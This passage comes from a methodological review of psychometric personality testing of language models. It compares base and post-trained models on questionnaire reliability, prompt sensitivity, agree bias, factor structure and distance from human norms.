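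Chat formatting is hard to equalize because most base models have seen few of the special markers that a chat model is trained to use around each turn. Giving both models plain text means testing the chat model outside its usual format, while adding the markers only for the chat model introduces a second difference between the models. It makes sense to test the chat model both ways. If its score differs as much between formats as it does from the base model's score, formatting may explain the gap.

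A system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation, can have a far larger effect. In TRAIT, GPT-4 scored 35.3 out of 100 on extraversion without any instruction about its personality, 95.7 when Lee and colleagues told it to be highly extraverted, and 3.2 when they told it to be low in extraversion. A single friendly line in one model's system prompt could produce a difference that looks like an effect of training.

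Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. At 0 it always picks the most probable word, at 1 it picks words in proportion to their probabilities, and above 1 it picks improbable words more often than that. The invented base model above would score 5 at temperature 0 but average about 3.34 over many runs at temperature 1. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou varied the temperature from 0 to 2 for six chat models. Higher temperatures went with higher extraversion (a correlation of 0.50) and lower neuroticism (−0.59), with no clear effect on the other three traits. They pooled the six models, so the pattern may not hold for each of them, but it's reason enough to use the same temperature for both models in a pair.

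### How TRAIT compares with ordinary questionnaires

Lee and colleagues built TRAIT to avoid several of these problems. They started with 71 statements from the Big Five Inventory and a short questionnaire on the Dark Triad. GPT-4 expanded these into 1,600 narrower descriptions, such as preferring sociable hobbies to solitary ones. For each description, the researchers drew 20 everyday situations at random from ATOMIC10×, a database of common-sense knowledge, and GPT-4 picked the five most relevant. For each of those, it wrote a scenario and a question with four options, two typical of someone high in the trait and two typical of someone low in it. This produced 8,000 questions.

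In one scenario, the user takes walks to clear their head, but the walks become sociable instead of peaceful when they invite friends. If the model recommends solo walks, that counts as low extraversion, and suggesting another friend to invite counts as high.

The researchers scored each item by reading the probabilities of the letters A to D, then reading them again with the high and low options in swapped positions. They averaged the two readings and recorded whether the most probable option was high or low. Swapping the positions cancels much of a model's bias toward particular letters. But recording only high or low discards the model's confidence, so a slight preference counts as much as a near-certain one.

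The next table compares the Big Five parts of four questionnaires. The figures are percentages averaged over the eight post-trained models, and lower is better. Perez and colleagues generated the yes/no items with language models.

| Questionnaire | Refused, free answer | Refused, multiple choice | Changed with prompt | Changed with option order | Changed with paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
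| Big Five Inventory | 53.9 | 30.8 | 37.2 | 62.0 | 22.9 |
| IPIP-NEO, 300 items | 49.5 | 28.1 | 44.5 | 62.3 | 24.5 |
| Yes/no items | 41.7 | 17.4 | 27.2 | 36.7 | 27.1 |
| TRAIT | 3.1 | 0.0 | 31.6 | 33.5 | 24.5 |

TRAIT's clearest advantage is that models refuse to answer it less often, probably because they are giving advice about the user's life instead of describing their own. Its results are no more consistent than the Big Five Inventory's when questions are paraphrased, and the yes/no items give more consistent results when the prompt changes.

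The gap in order sensitivity is also less impressive after accounting for guessing. Reversing the options changed 62.0% of answers on the Big Five Inventory and still changed 33.5% on TRAIT. A model guessing among five options would change its answer 80% of the time, whereas one guessing between "high" and "low" would change it half the time. Lee and colleagues compared the level of each answer to make chance agreement fairer, but if each of the five options counted as its own level, the two results would be 78% and 67% of their respective guessing rates.

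GPT-4 wrote the questions and options, labelled which facets of each trait they cover, and was also one of the models tested, which could bias the results. Chat models trained on text from GPT-4 or similar models may favour options because the phrasing is familiar, and a base model would have less of that bias. Lee and colleagues also warn that GPT-4 tends to reflect the outlook of the "Global North". In their check of the labels, two psychology graduates correctly guessed whether options were high or low on a trait for 97.5% of a 200-item sample. This confirms that the labels make sense to people, but it doesn't show that choosing those options reveals a personality.

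Some items also measure willingness to give good advice along with the trait. One asks whether the user should go to an exclusive show with a crucial deadline the next day, and scores going as high extraversion and staying home to work as low. GPT-4 recommended staying home, as most careful advisers would. The fall in extraversion that Lee and colleagues found after post-training could therefore partly be a rise in caution.

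### Do scores hold when the prompt changes?

Gupta and colleagues gave ChatGPT and three Llama 2 chat models 300 IPIP items, using their three prompts and a reversed version of each. ChatGPT's average extraversion was 4.57 with the lettered options, 3.22 with the numbered scale and 2.47 with the bare request for a number. ChatGPT's scores differed significantly between prompts in 29 of 30 statistical comparisons, and each Llama 2 model's scores did in 19 to 26. Gupta and colleagues advise against using such questionnaires to measure a language model's personality. They reject the more favourable verdict of Serapio-García and colleagues, which rested on language models playing many simulated respondents.

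An oddity in their scores weakens the case. With the lettered options reversed, Llama 2 13B scored exactly 4.0 on neuroticism with no variation across 60 items, and between 3.92 and 3.98 on the other four traits. A model that picked "Moderately Accurate" for everything would get those numbers only if nobody had reversed the scores of the reverse-keyed items. If that is what happened, the figures mostly measure how readily each model agreed under each prompt. Correctly keyed trait scores might have differed much less, though the models' answers would still have changed with the prompt.

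Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-3.5 in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*. They gave it the Big Five Inventory in 2,500 versions, which combined five instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five styles of option label and two option orders. Each prompt contained 17 to 27 items in random order. The scores clustered, apart from 77 outliers, nearly all of which combined Arabic or Chinese with numbered options in descending order. When the researchers compared the average score for each instruction, language or other setting with the average for the alternatives, only 7 of 135 differences exceeded 0.15 points.

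Huang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Gupta and colleagues taking the most likely of 5 or 10 responses, while their own study took the mean. That doesn't fit the method Gupta and colleagues describe. They asked each item at a temperature of 0.01, which almost always yields the most probable answer, and Huang and colleagues used a temperature of 0. The disagreement more likely comes from what each team averaged over. Huang and colleagues averaged each instruction's score over 500 settings, including both option orders, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. Gupta and colleagues compared single prompts. Both teams could be right, because a score from one prompt can be unreliable even when the average over many is stable.

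The standard deviation across the 2,500 settings was 0.3 or 0.4 for each trait. If the scores follow a bell curve, two settings picked at random would differ by 0.34 to 0.45 points on average. Huang and colleagues call the scores consistent because scores vary more between people, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 0.9. Reliability should instead be judged against how much one person's score changes when they retake the test.

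For a base model and its chat version, what matters is whether the gap between them survives a new prompt. In Lee and colleagues' results it sometimes doesn't, even with thousands of scenarios and balanced option orders:

| TRAIT score | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, Mistral 7B base | 47.9 | 30.1 | 45.8 |
| Extraversion, Mistral 7B chat | 31.6 | 32.0 | 31.5 |
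| **Change** | **−16.3** | **+1.9** | **−14.3** |
| Psychopathy, OLMo 7B base | 66.9 | 53.4 | 60.1 |
| Psychopathy, OLMo 7B chat | 22.2 | 21.3 | 74.0 |
| **Change** | **−44.7** | **−32.1** | **+13.9** |

Mistral's base model gives ratings that change with the prompt, while its chat model's ratings stay steady, so a study that checked only the chat model would miss the problem. With OLMo, the chat model's ratings jump instead. Giving both models the same single prompt is therefore not enough. A sound study should run both through the same large set of prompts and report how often the difference between their ratings keeps the same sign.

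### Repeating the test on newer models

If a model answers an identical prompt differently the second time, the difference comes only from randomness in its choice of words or from changes the company made between runs. Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024), in *Personality testing of large language models*, tested seven models on two occasions. Llama 3 and GPT-4o gave fairly similar answers both times, while GPT-4 and Gemini were less consistent. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) also reports that scores were unstable on repeated testing and shifted a lot when the input changed.

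The latest studies find more stability, though in models given a character to play. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models answered an eating-disorder questionnaire in the role of a patient. For 30% of the combinations of item and condition, the score was identical in all 50 runs. But over a neutral conversation of nine exchanges, the scores rose gradually in four of five models. Without an assigned character, scores differed so much between models that they covered nearly the whole scale. *Stable Personas* (2026) found less drift. Average self-reports moved by no more than 0.20 points between the 6th and 18th turns of a conversation.

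Many of the answers reflect a character the model was assigned, so these results provide little evidence about a chat model's default scores and none about a base model's. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2,500-setting test on a recent base model and its chat version.

### Test items in the training data

Personality questionnaires are all over the internet, often with their scoring keys, so models have probably seen them in training. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in 21 chat models, using the Big Five Inventory and three other questionnaires. They hid the key word in each item and asked each model to supply it. GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, against an average of 39%. When the researchers gave only the questionnaire's name and an item's number, the models' attempts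 to reproduce the item were, on average, no closer to the original than a general definition of the trait.

The models did much better at naming the trait an item measures, with an average accuracy score of 0.94 out of 1. Han, Song and colleagues count this as contamination too, but it is weak evidence of memorization, because anyone who understands the word "talkative" can work out that it concerns extraversion. They also found that GPT-5 could match a requested score to within 0.1 points on average, where random answers would miss by about 1.7 on a five-point scale. This is also weak evidence of memorization, but it does show that a capable model can produce whatever profile the situation seems to call for, whether or not it has memorized the test.

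A base model and its chat version share the same pretraining text, so both contain any test items memorized from it, but they may use those items differently. The base model might continue the form with answers from a published example, while the chat model might identify the form as a personality test and answer as a good assistant should. The study included no base models, so the size of this effect is unknown. A researcher can look for it by giving both models the original items and fresh paraphrases. If the models differ on the original items but not on the paraphrases, the gap probably comes from the test's presence in the training data.

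## Checking whether the answers are consistent and structured like people's

Suppose a model answers "Moderately Accurate" to all ten items of an extraversion scale, five of which are reverse-keyed. It gets 4 points on five items and 2 on the other five, for an average of 3. That would be a fairly ordinary score for a person, but the model has agreed both that it is the life of the party and that it keeps in the background, so its score doesn't describe any personality.

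Psychologists have standard checks for problems like this one. These checks mainly test the third meaning of "human-like", whether items and traits correlate as they do in people. If a model fails them, its average scores are also a poor basis for comparison, because it isn't clear what they measure.

### Agreeing with opposite statements

A simple check is to score the regular and the reverse-keyed items separately. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, call the gap between the two averages "agree bias":

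$$a = \bar{s}_{\text{regular}} - \bar{s}_{\text{reverse-keyed}}$$

Both averages use the points after reversal. A respondent whose answers depend only on the trait should get about 0. The model above gets 4 − 2 = 2, and a model that always picks "Very Accurate" gets 5 − 1 = 4.

Sühr and colleagues gave a 50-item IPIP personality questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the chat version of Llama 2 70B, and compared their answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken it online. The average person's agree bias, the tendency to agree with items regardless of their content, was close to 0. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored about 1.5, which fewer than one person in 200 reaches. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people but not rare enough to be statistically significant.

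They suggest that RLHF might be the cause, because the people who rate answers may prefer models that agree with them. They can't tell from this study, because all three models had been through RLHF and there were no base models to compare them with. But RLHF is unlikely to be the only cause, since one base model in Song and colleagues' study picked "Very Accurate" for nearly every item, which would give it an agree bias close to 4.

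Some clinical questionnaires include scales that flag careless or one-sided answering. *MindShift* (2025) used one of these, a long true-or-false questionnaire called the MMPI. Falcon-7B Instruct answered "true" 96% of the time, so the researchers discarded its profile.

### Cronbach's alpha

Agree bias needs only one completed questionnaire. Cronbach's alpha, the most common measure of reliability, needs many, because it measures how far the answers to different items rise and fall together from one respondent to the next:

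$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of items, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the respondents' scores on item $i$, and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of their total scores. Both variances are computed after reversing the scores on reverse-keyed items.

If the items are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the total, and alpha is 0. If people who score high on one item tend to score high on the rest, the totals vary more than that. For example, if ten items each have a variance of 1 and every pair correlates at 0.3, the total has a variance of 10 + 90 × 0.3 = 37, and alpha is (10/9) × (1 − 10/37) = 0.81. Researchers usually want at least 0.70.

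Alpha rises with the length of the test. If each pair of items correlates at only 0.1, ten items give an alpha of 0.53, but sixty give 0.87. This matters because the IPIP-NEO has sixty items for each trait, while the Big Five Inventory has eight to ten.

Alpha can also be negative. For example, respondents might ignore the statements and differ only in which option they repeat, with one answering 2 to everything and another answering 5. On a balanced ten-item scale, they would all total 30 points. With a little random noise, the totals would vary slightly but the individual items would vary much more, so the fraction in the formula would be very large and alpha would fall far below zero.

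### A crowd of simulated respondents

Alpha can't be computed from a single respondent, and a language model is only one. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) therefore varied the prompt to simulate many respondents. They combined 50 short descriptions of people, such as someone who likes to garden and plays guitar in a local band, with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the options. This gave 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 simulated response profiles.

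Each of 18 models then completed the IPIP-NEO, the Big Five Inventory and 11 other scales under every profile, for a total of 523,750 answers per model. The researchers put each item in a separate prompt and recorded the option with the highest probability, so base models couldn't fail just because they tend to generate off-topic text.

Using two Big Five questionnaires makes it possible to check validity as well as reliability. Convergent validity means that two tests of the same trait agree: profiles with high extraversion on the IPIP-NEO should also have high extraversion on the Big Five Inventory. Serapio-García and colleagues required an average correlation of at least 0.60. Discriminant validity means that tests of different traits don't agree nearly as well. They measured it as

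$$\Delta = r_{\text{same trait}} - \overline{|r_{\text{different traits}}|}$$

and required an average of at least 0.40. The table shows the six pairs of base and chat models of the same size. The alphas are for IPIP-NEO conscientiousness, and the other figures are averages over the five traits.

| Pair | Alpha, base | Alpha, chat | Same-trait correlation, base | Same-trait correlation, chat | Δ, base | Δ, chat |
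|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM / Flan-PaLM 62B | −0.55 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.87 | −0.24 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.05 | 0.84 | −0.01 | 0.59 | −0.03 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.07 | 0.93 | −0.01 | 0.82 | −0.05 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.28 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

The chat models did far better than the base models. Larger chat models generally did better than smaller ones, but size made no difference to the base models, and Llama 2 70B did as badly as Llama 2 7B.

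The base models are unreliable in at least two different ways, though. PaLM's alphas ranged from −0.55 to 0.67 across the five traits, yet Guttman's lambda-6, which measures how well the other items on a scale predict each item, was between 0.92 and 0.99. Its answers were closely related to one another but not in the direction the scoring key implies, as would happen if its tendency to agree with items (acquiescence) varied. In the Llama 2 base models, lambda-6 never exceeded 0.12, so their answers to different items were almost unrelated, as they would be if the models were guessing.

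The high alphas also need careful interpretation. Llama 2-Chat 7B's extraversion alpha of 0.83 is good by the usual standards, but with sixty items of roughly equal variance, an average correlation of only about 0.075 between items is enough to produce it.

The pairs in the table had different kinds of post-training. Google made Flan-PaLM by supervised fine-tuning on a large collection of tasks, without RLHF, and it has the highest alpha and same-trait correlation of the six models. Llama 2-Chat had supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF. A model can evidently reach these levels of consistency without RLHF, and the study can't show whether RLHF adds to them.

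Discriminant validity is the weakest part of the results. GPT-3.5 failed because its different traits correlated at 0.55, too close to its average same-trait correlation of 0.84. Even in GPT-4o, which was among the best models on every check, different traits correlated at 0.42. Serapio-García and colleagues note that people's Big Five traits are only weakly correlated. Some passes are also uncertain because the paper's two tables give different values. Llama 2-Chat 70B has a Δ of 0.42 in one and 0.39 in the other, and GPT-4o mini has 0.43 and 0.38. For both models, only the higher value meets the 0.40 threshold.

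The 11 further scales tested criterion validity, meaning whether a trait is related to other things as it is in people. In Flan-PaLM 540B, for example, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement. Base models mostly failed this test too, but PaLM 62B's agreeableness correlated with low aggression about as strongly as it should. All 11 scales are also questionnaires, which the models answered under the same simulated profiles, so this test still compares one set of self-reports with another.

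The journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), covers 18 models and reaches the same conclusions, including that the scores are reliable and valid only for some models and "under specific prompting configurations".

### Five factors and measurement invariance

Alpha concerns one scale at a time. Factor analysis takes all the items together and finds a small number of underlying dimensions, or factors, that account for which answers rise and fall together. The simplest model of one item is

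$$x_i = \tau_i + \lambda_i w + \varepsilon_i$$

where $x_i$ is the answer to item $i$ and $w$ is the respondent's level of the trait. The intercept $\tau_i$ is the expected answer when $w$ is zero, the loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the item reflects the trait, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else that affects the answer. In a good Big Five questionnaire, each item has a large loading on its own trait's factor and small loadings on the other four. Reverse-keyed items load in the opposite direction.

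A test has measurement invariance if this relation between trait and answer is the same in two groups. Researchers usually check first for metric invariance, which means the loadings are equal, and then for scalar invariance, which means the intercepts are equal too. Comparing two groups' average scores requires scalar invariance. Suppose post-training has taught a model to deny having feelings. It will then rate "Have frequent mood swings" lower than a person with the same level of neuroticism would, if a model can be said to have such a level, and the difference between the model's average score and people's won't reflect a difference in neuroticism.

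In another experiment, Sühr and colleagues gave the same three chat models the BFI-2, a 60-item update of the Big Five Inventory. They added persona descriptions from Serapio-García and colleagues and collected 100 completed questionnaires per model in each set-up. None of the models reproduced the five separate groups of items that appear in human data, though GPT-4 came closest.

The next table shows alpha and the fit of three factor models when each item was in a separate prompt. The measure of fit is the comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect and 0.95 is the usual standard. The first two fit columns are averages across the traits, which the researchers modelled separately.

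| Respondents | Alpha | Fit, one factor per trait | Fit, three facets per trait | Fit, all five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B chat | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

GPT-4's answers are slightly more reliable than people's as measured by alpha, and Llama 2's are about as reliable. But when the researchers split each trait in the factor models into its three facets (extraversion, for instance, into sociability, assertiveness and energy level), the fit improved for people and fell sharply for GPT-4.

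Sühr and colleagues conclude that alpha is meaningless as a measure of reliability when the factor model fits badly. Applied strictly, that rule would also cast doubt on the human alphas, because the model's fit to people's answers falls short of the 0.95 standard in every column. The fit comes close only when the model has an additional factor for acquiescence, and the software couldn't find a solution for that model with any of the language models' data.

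The conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. One hundred questionnaires is a small sample for a 60-item model, which may explain some of the poor fit. The human figure for all five traits together comes from a different questionnaire. The team also didn't run the formal test of measurement invariance, which makes sense only when the factor model already fits each group. Instead, they inferred from the human model's poor fit that invariance fails.

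Still, the more favourable study supports the same conclusion. Serapio-García and colleagues also ran a factor analysis, but warned that reusing 50 descriptions 25 times each doesn't give the random variation the method needs. More than 72% of the IPIP-NEO items loaded on the expected factor in Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, but fewer than 45% did in Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral Instruct. In Llama 2-Chat 70B, the ordinary extraversion score had an alpha of 0.89 but correlated at only 0.19 with the factor labelled extraversion.

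*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) also describes factor analyses of several personality tests in which the factors were arbitrary and didn't match those found in people.

### Why a model can pass one check and fail the other

A model can answer the items for each trait consistently and still fail to separate the traits. For example, a model that distinguished the people it plays only by how likeable they are would respond to a likeable description by moving every answer towards the desirable end, whether the item measured extraversion, agreeableness or anything else. The sixty extraversion items would then rise and fall together, so alpha would be high, and two extraversion questionnaires would agree almost perfectly. But the other four traits would move with extraversion, and a factor analysis would find one factor where people have five. Real models make more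 distinctions than that, but correlations of 0.4 to 0.55 between different traits suggest that many of them tend towards this pattern.

The source of the variation matters just as much. Simulated respondents differ because the researcher gave them different prompts, whereas people already differ before a study begins. When Sühr and colleagues also gave the GPT models the BFI-2 without personas, at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, the models gave the same answer to most items every time, which left nothing to analyse. They got usable data without personas only by fixing the answer to the first item and letting the model continue from there.

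A high alpha across personas therefore shows that a model can turn a few facts about someone into a coherent set of answers, which tests its ability to portray a character more than the consistency of its own personality. If a base model ignores the description, its answers vary only with the wording of the prompt, so its alpha could be near zero even if its default answers fitted together perfectly. Much of Llama 2's jump from about 0.05 to 0.9 may simply reflect the chat version following the instruction to "respond in a way that matches this description".

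That would be a real effect of post-training, and useful to anyone who wants a model to play many people, but it would be little evidence that the assistant itself has acquired a human-like personality.

Chat models do well on this kind of test even with a short questionnaire, where length inflates alpha less. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) gave models personas and the 44-item Big Five Inventory. The average alphas for the five traits were between 0.79 and 0.86, about the same as in a sample of 711 American students, but the scores barely predicted behaviour.

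### Six base models and their chat versions

Han and colleagues used no personas in their experiment. Each of their six base models and six chat versions answered every item 27 times, three times for each combination of three temperatures and three neutral system prompts (one of them empty). Differences among the answers therefore come from randomness, small changes in the prompt and the models themselves.

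The chat models' scores varied less than the base models' on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and a separate measure of self-regulation, but not on agreeableness. The direction of this change is safer to rely on than its size, because the paper gives two sets of figures. The introduction gives a fall of 40.0% for the Big Five and 45.1% for self-regulation, while a figure caption gives a fall of 60–66% in the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the middle score). The introduction may use standard deviations and the caption variances, since a 40% fall in the standard deviation is a 64% fall in the variance. But the caption names a different measure, and the 45.1% fall would become 70%, which is outside the caption's range.

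The test compares the spread of all the base models' scores with that of all the chat models' scores. The chat models' spread could be smaller because each model answers more consistently or because the six have become more alike.

Han and colleagues base their claim about human-like structure on how the Big Five relate to self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. The table gives the regression coefficients and the directions they expected from research on people.

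| Trait | Expected in people | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | positive | 7.62 | 12.32 |
| Openness | positive | no clear link | 15.23 |
| Agreeableness | positive | 6.60 | 11.36 |
| Neuroticism | negative | no clear link | −16.27 |
| Extraversion | mixed | no clear link | 23.33 |

All four traits with a clear expectation have the right sign in the chat models, compared with two in the base models. This is the best evidence in the study that post-training makes the relations among traits more human-like. (The paper describes the self-regulation scores as standardized, but nothing can change by 23 standard deviations here, so the coefficients are probably in the questionnaire's original points.)

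The sizes of the links match the human findings less well than their signs do. Han and colleagues describe conscientiousness as the trait that consistently predicts self-regulation in people, but its link to self-regulation in the chat models is the second weakest. The strongest link is with extraversion, for which the human findings are mixed. We would also expect this pattern if some models or runs produced more flattering self-descriptions than others, with more of every desirable trait and less neuroticism. With only six models in each group, a few such differences could produce all five links.

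Han and colleagues misread the coefficients for average scores, 1.48 for openness and −1.20 for neuroticism, as gaps in standard deviations. They are log-odds. With the other traits held equal, a score one standard deviation higher on openness multiplies the odds that a model is a chat model by $e^{1.48} = 4.4$, and a score one standard deviation higher on neuroticism multiplies them by 0.30.

### Comparing models with one another

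Researchers can also get variation without personas by treating each model as one respondent. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, emotions, values, ways of thinking and well-being. They reduced each questionnaire to a single score per model and looked for dimensions shared across the questionnaires. The first dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance between models, and the next for 12.0%.

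The researchers call the main dimension the Pinocchio dimension. Models that scored high on it tended to accept statements about feelings, bodily sensations and inner speech as true of themselves. Command-R7B scored highest, at 8.05, and GPT-5.4-Pro scored lowest, at −10.34, while the closely related GPT-5.4 scored 1.42.

To test this interpretation, the researchers also asked the models to answer as a typical human. On some items, the models disagreed much less with one another in this role than when answering as themselves. A score based mainly on those items correlated at 0.86 with the Pinocchio dimension, which suggests that the models differ more in what they will claim about themselves than in how they represent people.

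Claims of inner experience are only part of what the dimension measures. Psychology students rated the items without knowing the hypothesis or seeing the models' answers. Items about inner life tended to be positively associated with the dimension (a standardized coefficient of 0.23), but socially desirable items had a stronger, negative association (−0.41). Answers from a model at the high end include more claims of inner experience and are less flattering to the model. Together, the six properties the students rated explained 22.1% of the differences among items, so most of the dimension's meaning remains unexplained.

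The result shows that a difference between two models on a personality questionnaire may have little to do with the trait the questionnaire is named after. It does not show that the Big Five collapse into one trait in language models, because the analysis reduced the BFI-2 to a single score, weighted towards whatever its items had most in common. This removed most of the differences among its five traits before the main calculation.

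The researchers suspected that post-training creates the dimension but couldn't test this without base models. Some of them tested it two months later in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026), which split the dimension into two scales of 24 items. One covers distress, loss of control and personal flaws, and the other covers warmth, pleasure, absorption and a sense of meaning. They gave both scales to 206 open-weight models, including 67 base models whose post-trained versions also had usable scores.

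On a scale from 0 to 1, post-training raised the warmth score by 0.20 on average, and the score rose in 62 of the 67 pairs. The distress score hardly changed on average (+0.04), but in individual pairs it moved by as much as 0.4 in either direction.

A formal test of measurement invariance in this study rejected equal loadings between base and post-trained models. The difference was mostly in the distress scale, where the average loading was 0.61 in base models and 0.70 in post-trained ones. The warmth loadings were nearly identical, at 0.65 and 0.64. The evidence for a rise in warmth is therefore stronger than the evidence for any change in distress, although equal loadings alone don't guarantee that average scores are comparable.

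The distress scale's alpha was 0.62 in base models and 0.87 in post-trained ones. This difference did not come from a persona, so it is better evidence than Llama 2's jump that post-training makes a model's own answers more consistent. Part of the gap may still come from the method. The researchers drew one answer per item at a temperature of 1. A base model that spreads its probability over several options will give noisier answers under this method than a chat model that puts 90% on one, even if their average preferences are equally coherent. The researchers also restricted the base models' output to the numbers on the scale but gave the post-trained models their usual chat format, because a base model in a pilot test gave usable answers in the chat format only about 5% of the time.

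Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever they say, is a problem here too. Only four of the 24 items on each scale are reverse-keyed, so a model that always answered 4 out of 5 would average 3.67, instead of the 3 it would average if half the items were reversed. The distress and warmth scores correlated at 0.36 across models, which would be an odd pattern for personality traits. When the researchers used pairs of opposite statements to adjust for each model's acquiescence, the correlation fell to 0.03.

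Plisiecki and colleagues also scored OLMo checkpoints from successive stages of post-training. The large changes in the distress score occurred during SFT, and DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards refined them without reversing them. Lee and colleagues had found a similar pattern in Tulu 2, where nearly all of the change in TRAIT scores occurred during SFT.

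## Comparing average scores with human norms

Most studies that say a model is or isn't human-like compare its average score on each trait with a human average. This is the first of the five meanings of "human-like". Researchers can measure the distance between the two averages in several ways, and whether RLHF seems to have made a model more human-like can depend on which one they use.

### Three measures of distance

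The simplest measure is the absolute difference in points. If people average 3.72 on agreeableness and a model scores 4.20, the model is 0.48 points away. The second measure divides the difference by the human standard deviation:

$$z_t = \frac{m_t - h_t}{s_t}$$

Here $m_t$ is the model's average score on trait $t$, $h_t$ is the human average and $s_t$ is the human standard deviation. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) uses this formula with norms from 603,322 people, taken from the same public dataset that Sühr and colleagues used. The paper also gives the range that contains the middle 95% of people's scores. The third measure averages the absolute distances over the five traits.

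A difference in scale points doesn't account for how much people vary. In the norms used below, half a point is one standard deviation on agreeableness but three-quarters of one on neuroticism. Measuring in standard deviations corrects for this, but standard deviations depend on the sample, and a sample of similar people makes any model look more unusual. An average over traits doesn't show trade-offs, because a model can move much closer to people on two traits and much further away on two others while its average difference stays the same.

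If scores follow a bell curve, people are on average about 0.8 standard deviations from the mean on a given trait. A model with an average distance of 0.8 is therefore about as unusual as a typical person, and a model with a distance of zero on all five traits would be much closer to the average than almost anyone.

### Finding the right norms for text-davinci

*RealBehavior* is one of the few studies that compare models with and without RLHF against a human norm. The researchers tested three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. OpenAI made text-davinci-001 by supervised fine-tuning, partly on human-written answers, and text-davinci-002 in a similar way from a model pretrained on code. According to the researchers, text-davinci-003 is text-davinci-002 with RLHF added. None of the three is a base model, so the study compares supervised fine-tuning alone with supervised fine-tuning plus RLHF.

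The researchers cite Johnson (2014), *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*, for their human averages, which come from 320,128 people. That paper introduced the 120-item questionnaire they used, the IPIP-NEO-120, but none of its five samples has 320,128 people. Kajonius and Johnson (2019), *Assessing the Structure of the Five Factor Model of Personality*, has a sample of that size, and its alphas match the human alphas in *RealBehavior*, so the researchers probably cited the wrong paper.

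Kajonius and Johnson report trait averages on a scale from 4 to 20. Dividing by four puts them on the usual five-point scale, and subtracting the rescaled neuroticism score from 6 gives emotional stability. The next table compares the models with these norms. A plus sign means the model scored above the human average.

| Trait | Human mean (SD) | 002 | 003 | Gap, 002 | Gap, 003 | Gap in SDs, 002 | Gap in SDs, 003 |
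|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 3.72 (0.50) | 2.89 | 4.20 | −0.83 | +0.48 | −1.65 | +0.96 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.74 (0.59) | 3.25 | 4.67 | −0.49 | +0.93 | −0.83 | +1.59 |
| Extraversion | 3.42 (0.59) | 3.55 | 3.57 | +0.13 | +0.15 | +0.22 | +0.25 |
| Emotional stability | 3.23 (0.67) | 2.11 | 2.61 | −1.12 | −0.62 | −1.68 | −0.92 |
| Openness | 3.43 (0.52) | 3.37 | 3.89 | −0.06 | +0.46 | −0.11 | +0.90 |
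| **Average distance** | | | | **0.52** | **0.53** | **0.90** | **0.93** |

On average, the model with RLHF is no closer to human scores than text-davinci-002 is. It is closer on agreeableness, although it overshoots the human average, and on emotional stability, where it is still well below that average. On conscientiousness and openness, it overshoots so far that it ends up further away. Extraversion barely changes.

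The researchers describe the human averages as lying between the two models' scores, which is true on this questionnaire for agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. But both models score above the human average on extraversion and below it on emotional stability.

Other ways of averaging make RLHF look better. If positive and negative gaps cancel, the overall distance falls from 0.47 points to 0.28 after RLHF. If larger gaps count for more, as in a root mean square, it falls from 0.66 to 0.59. RLHF appears to have changed the direction of the gaps much more than their size.

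### How the choice of people changes the answer

The 320,128 people were American visitors to a website that gave them feedback on their personality. Their average age was 28, and 60% were women. Kajonius and Johnson say the sample probably doesn't represent the country, and that people interested in psychology tend to score high on altruism, interest in ideas and awareness of emotions. If the sample has this bias, the general population is less agreeable and less open than these norms indicate, and text-davinci-003 exceeded the human average by more than the table shows.

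A single average also hides differences between groups. *Sex differences in 30 facets of the five factor model of personality* (2018), which also uses a sample of 320,128, found that women scored 0.58 standard deviations higher than men on agreeableness. That implies averages of about 3.83 for women and 3.55 for men. RLHF reduced the agreeableness gap with the women's average from 0.94 points to 0.37, but the gap with the men's average barely changed, from 0.66 to 0.65.

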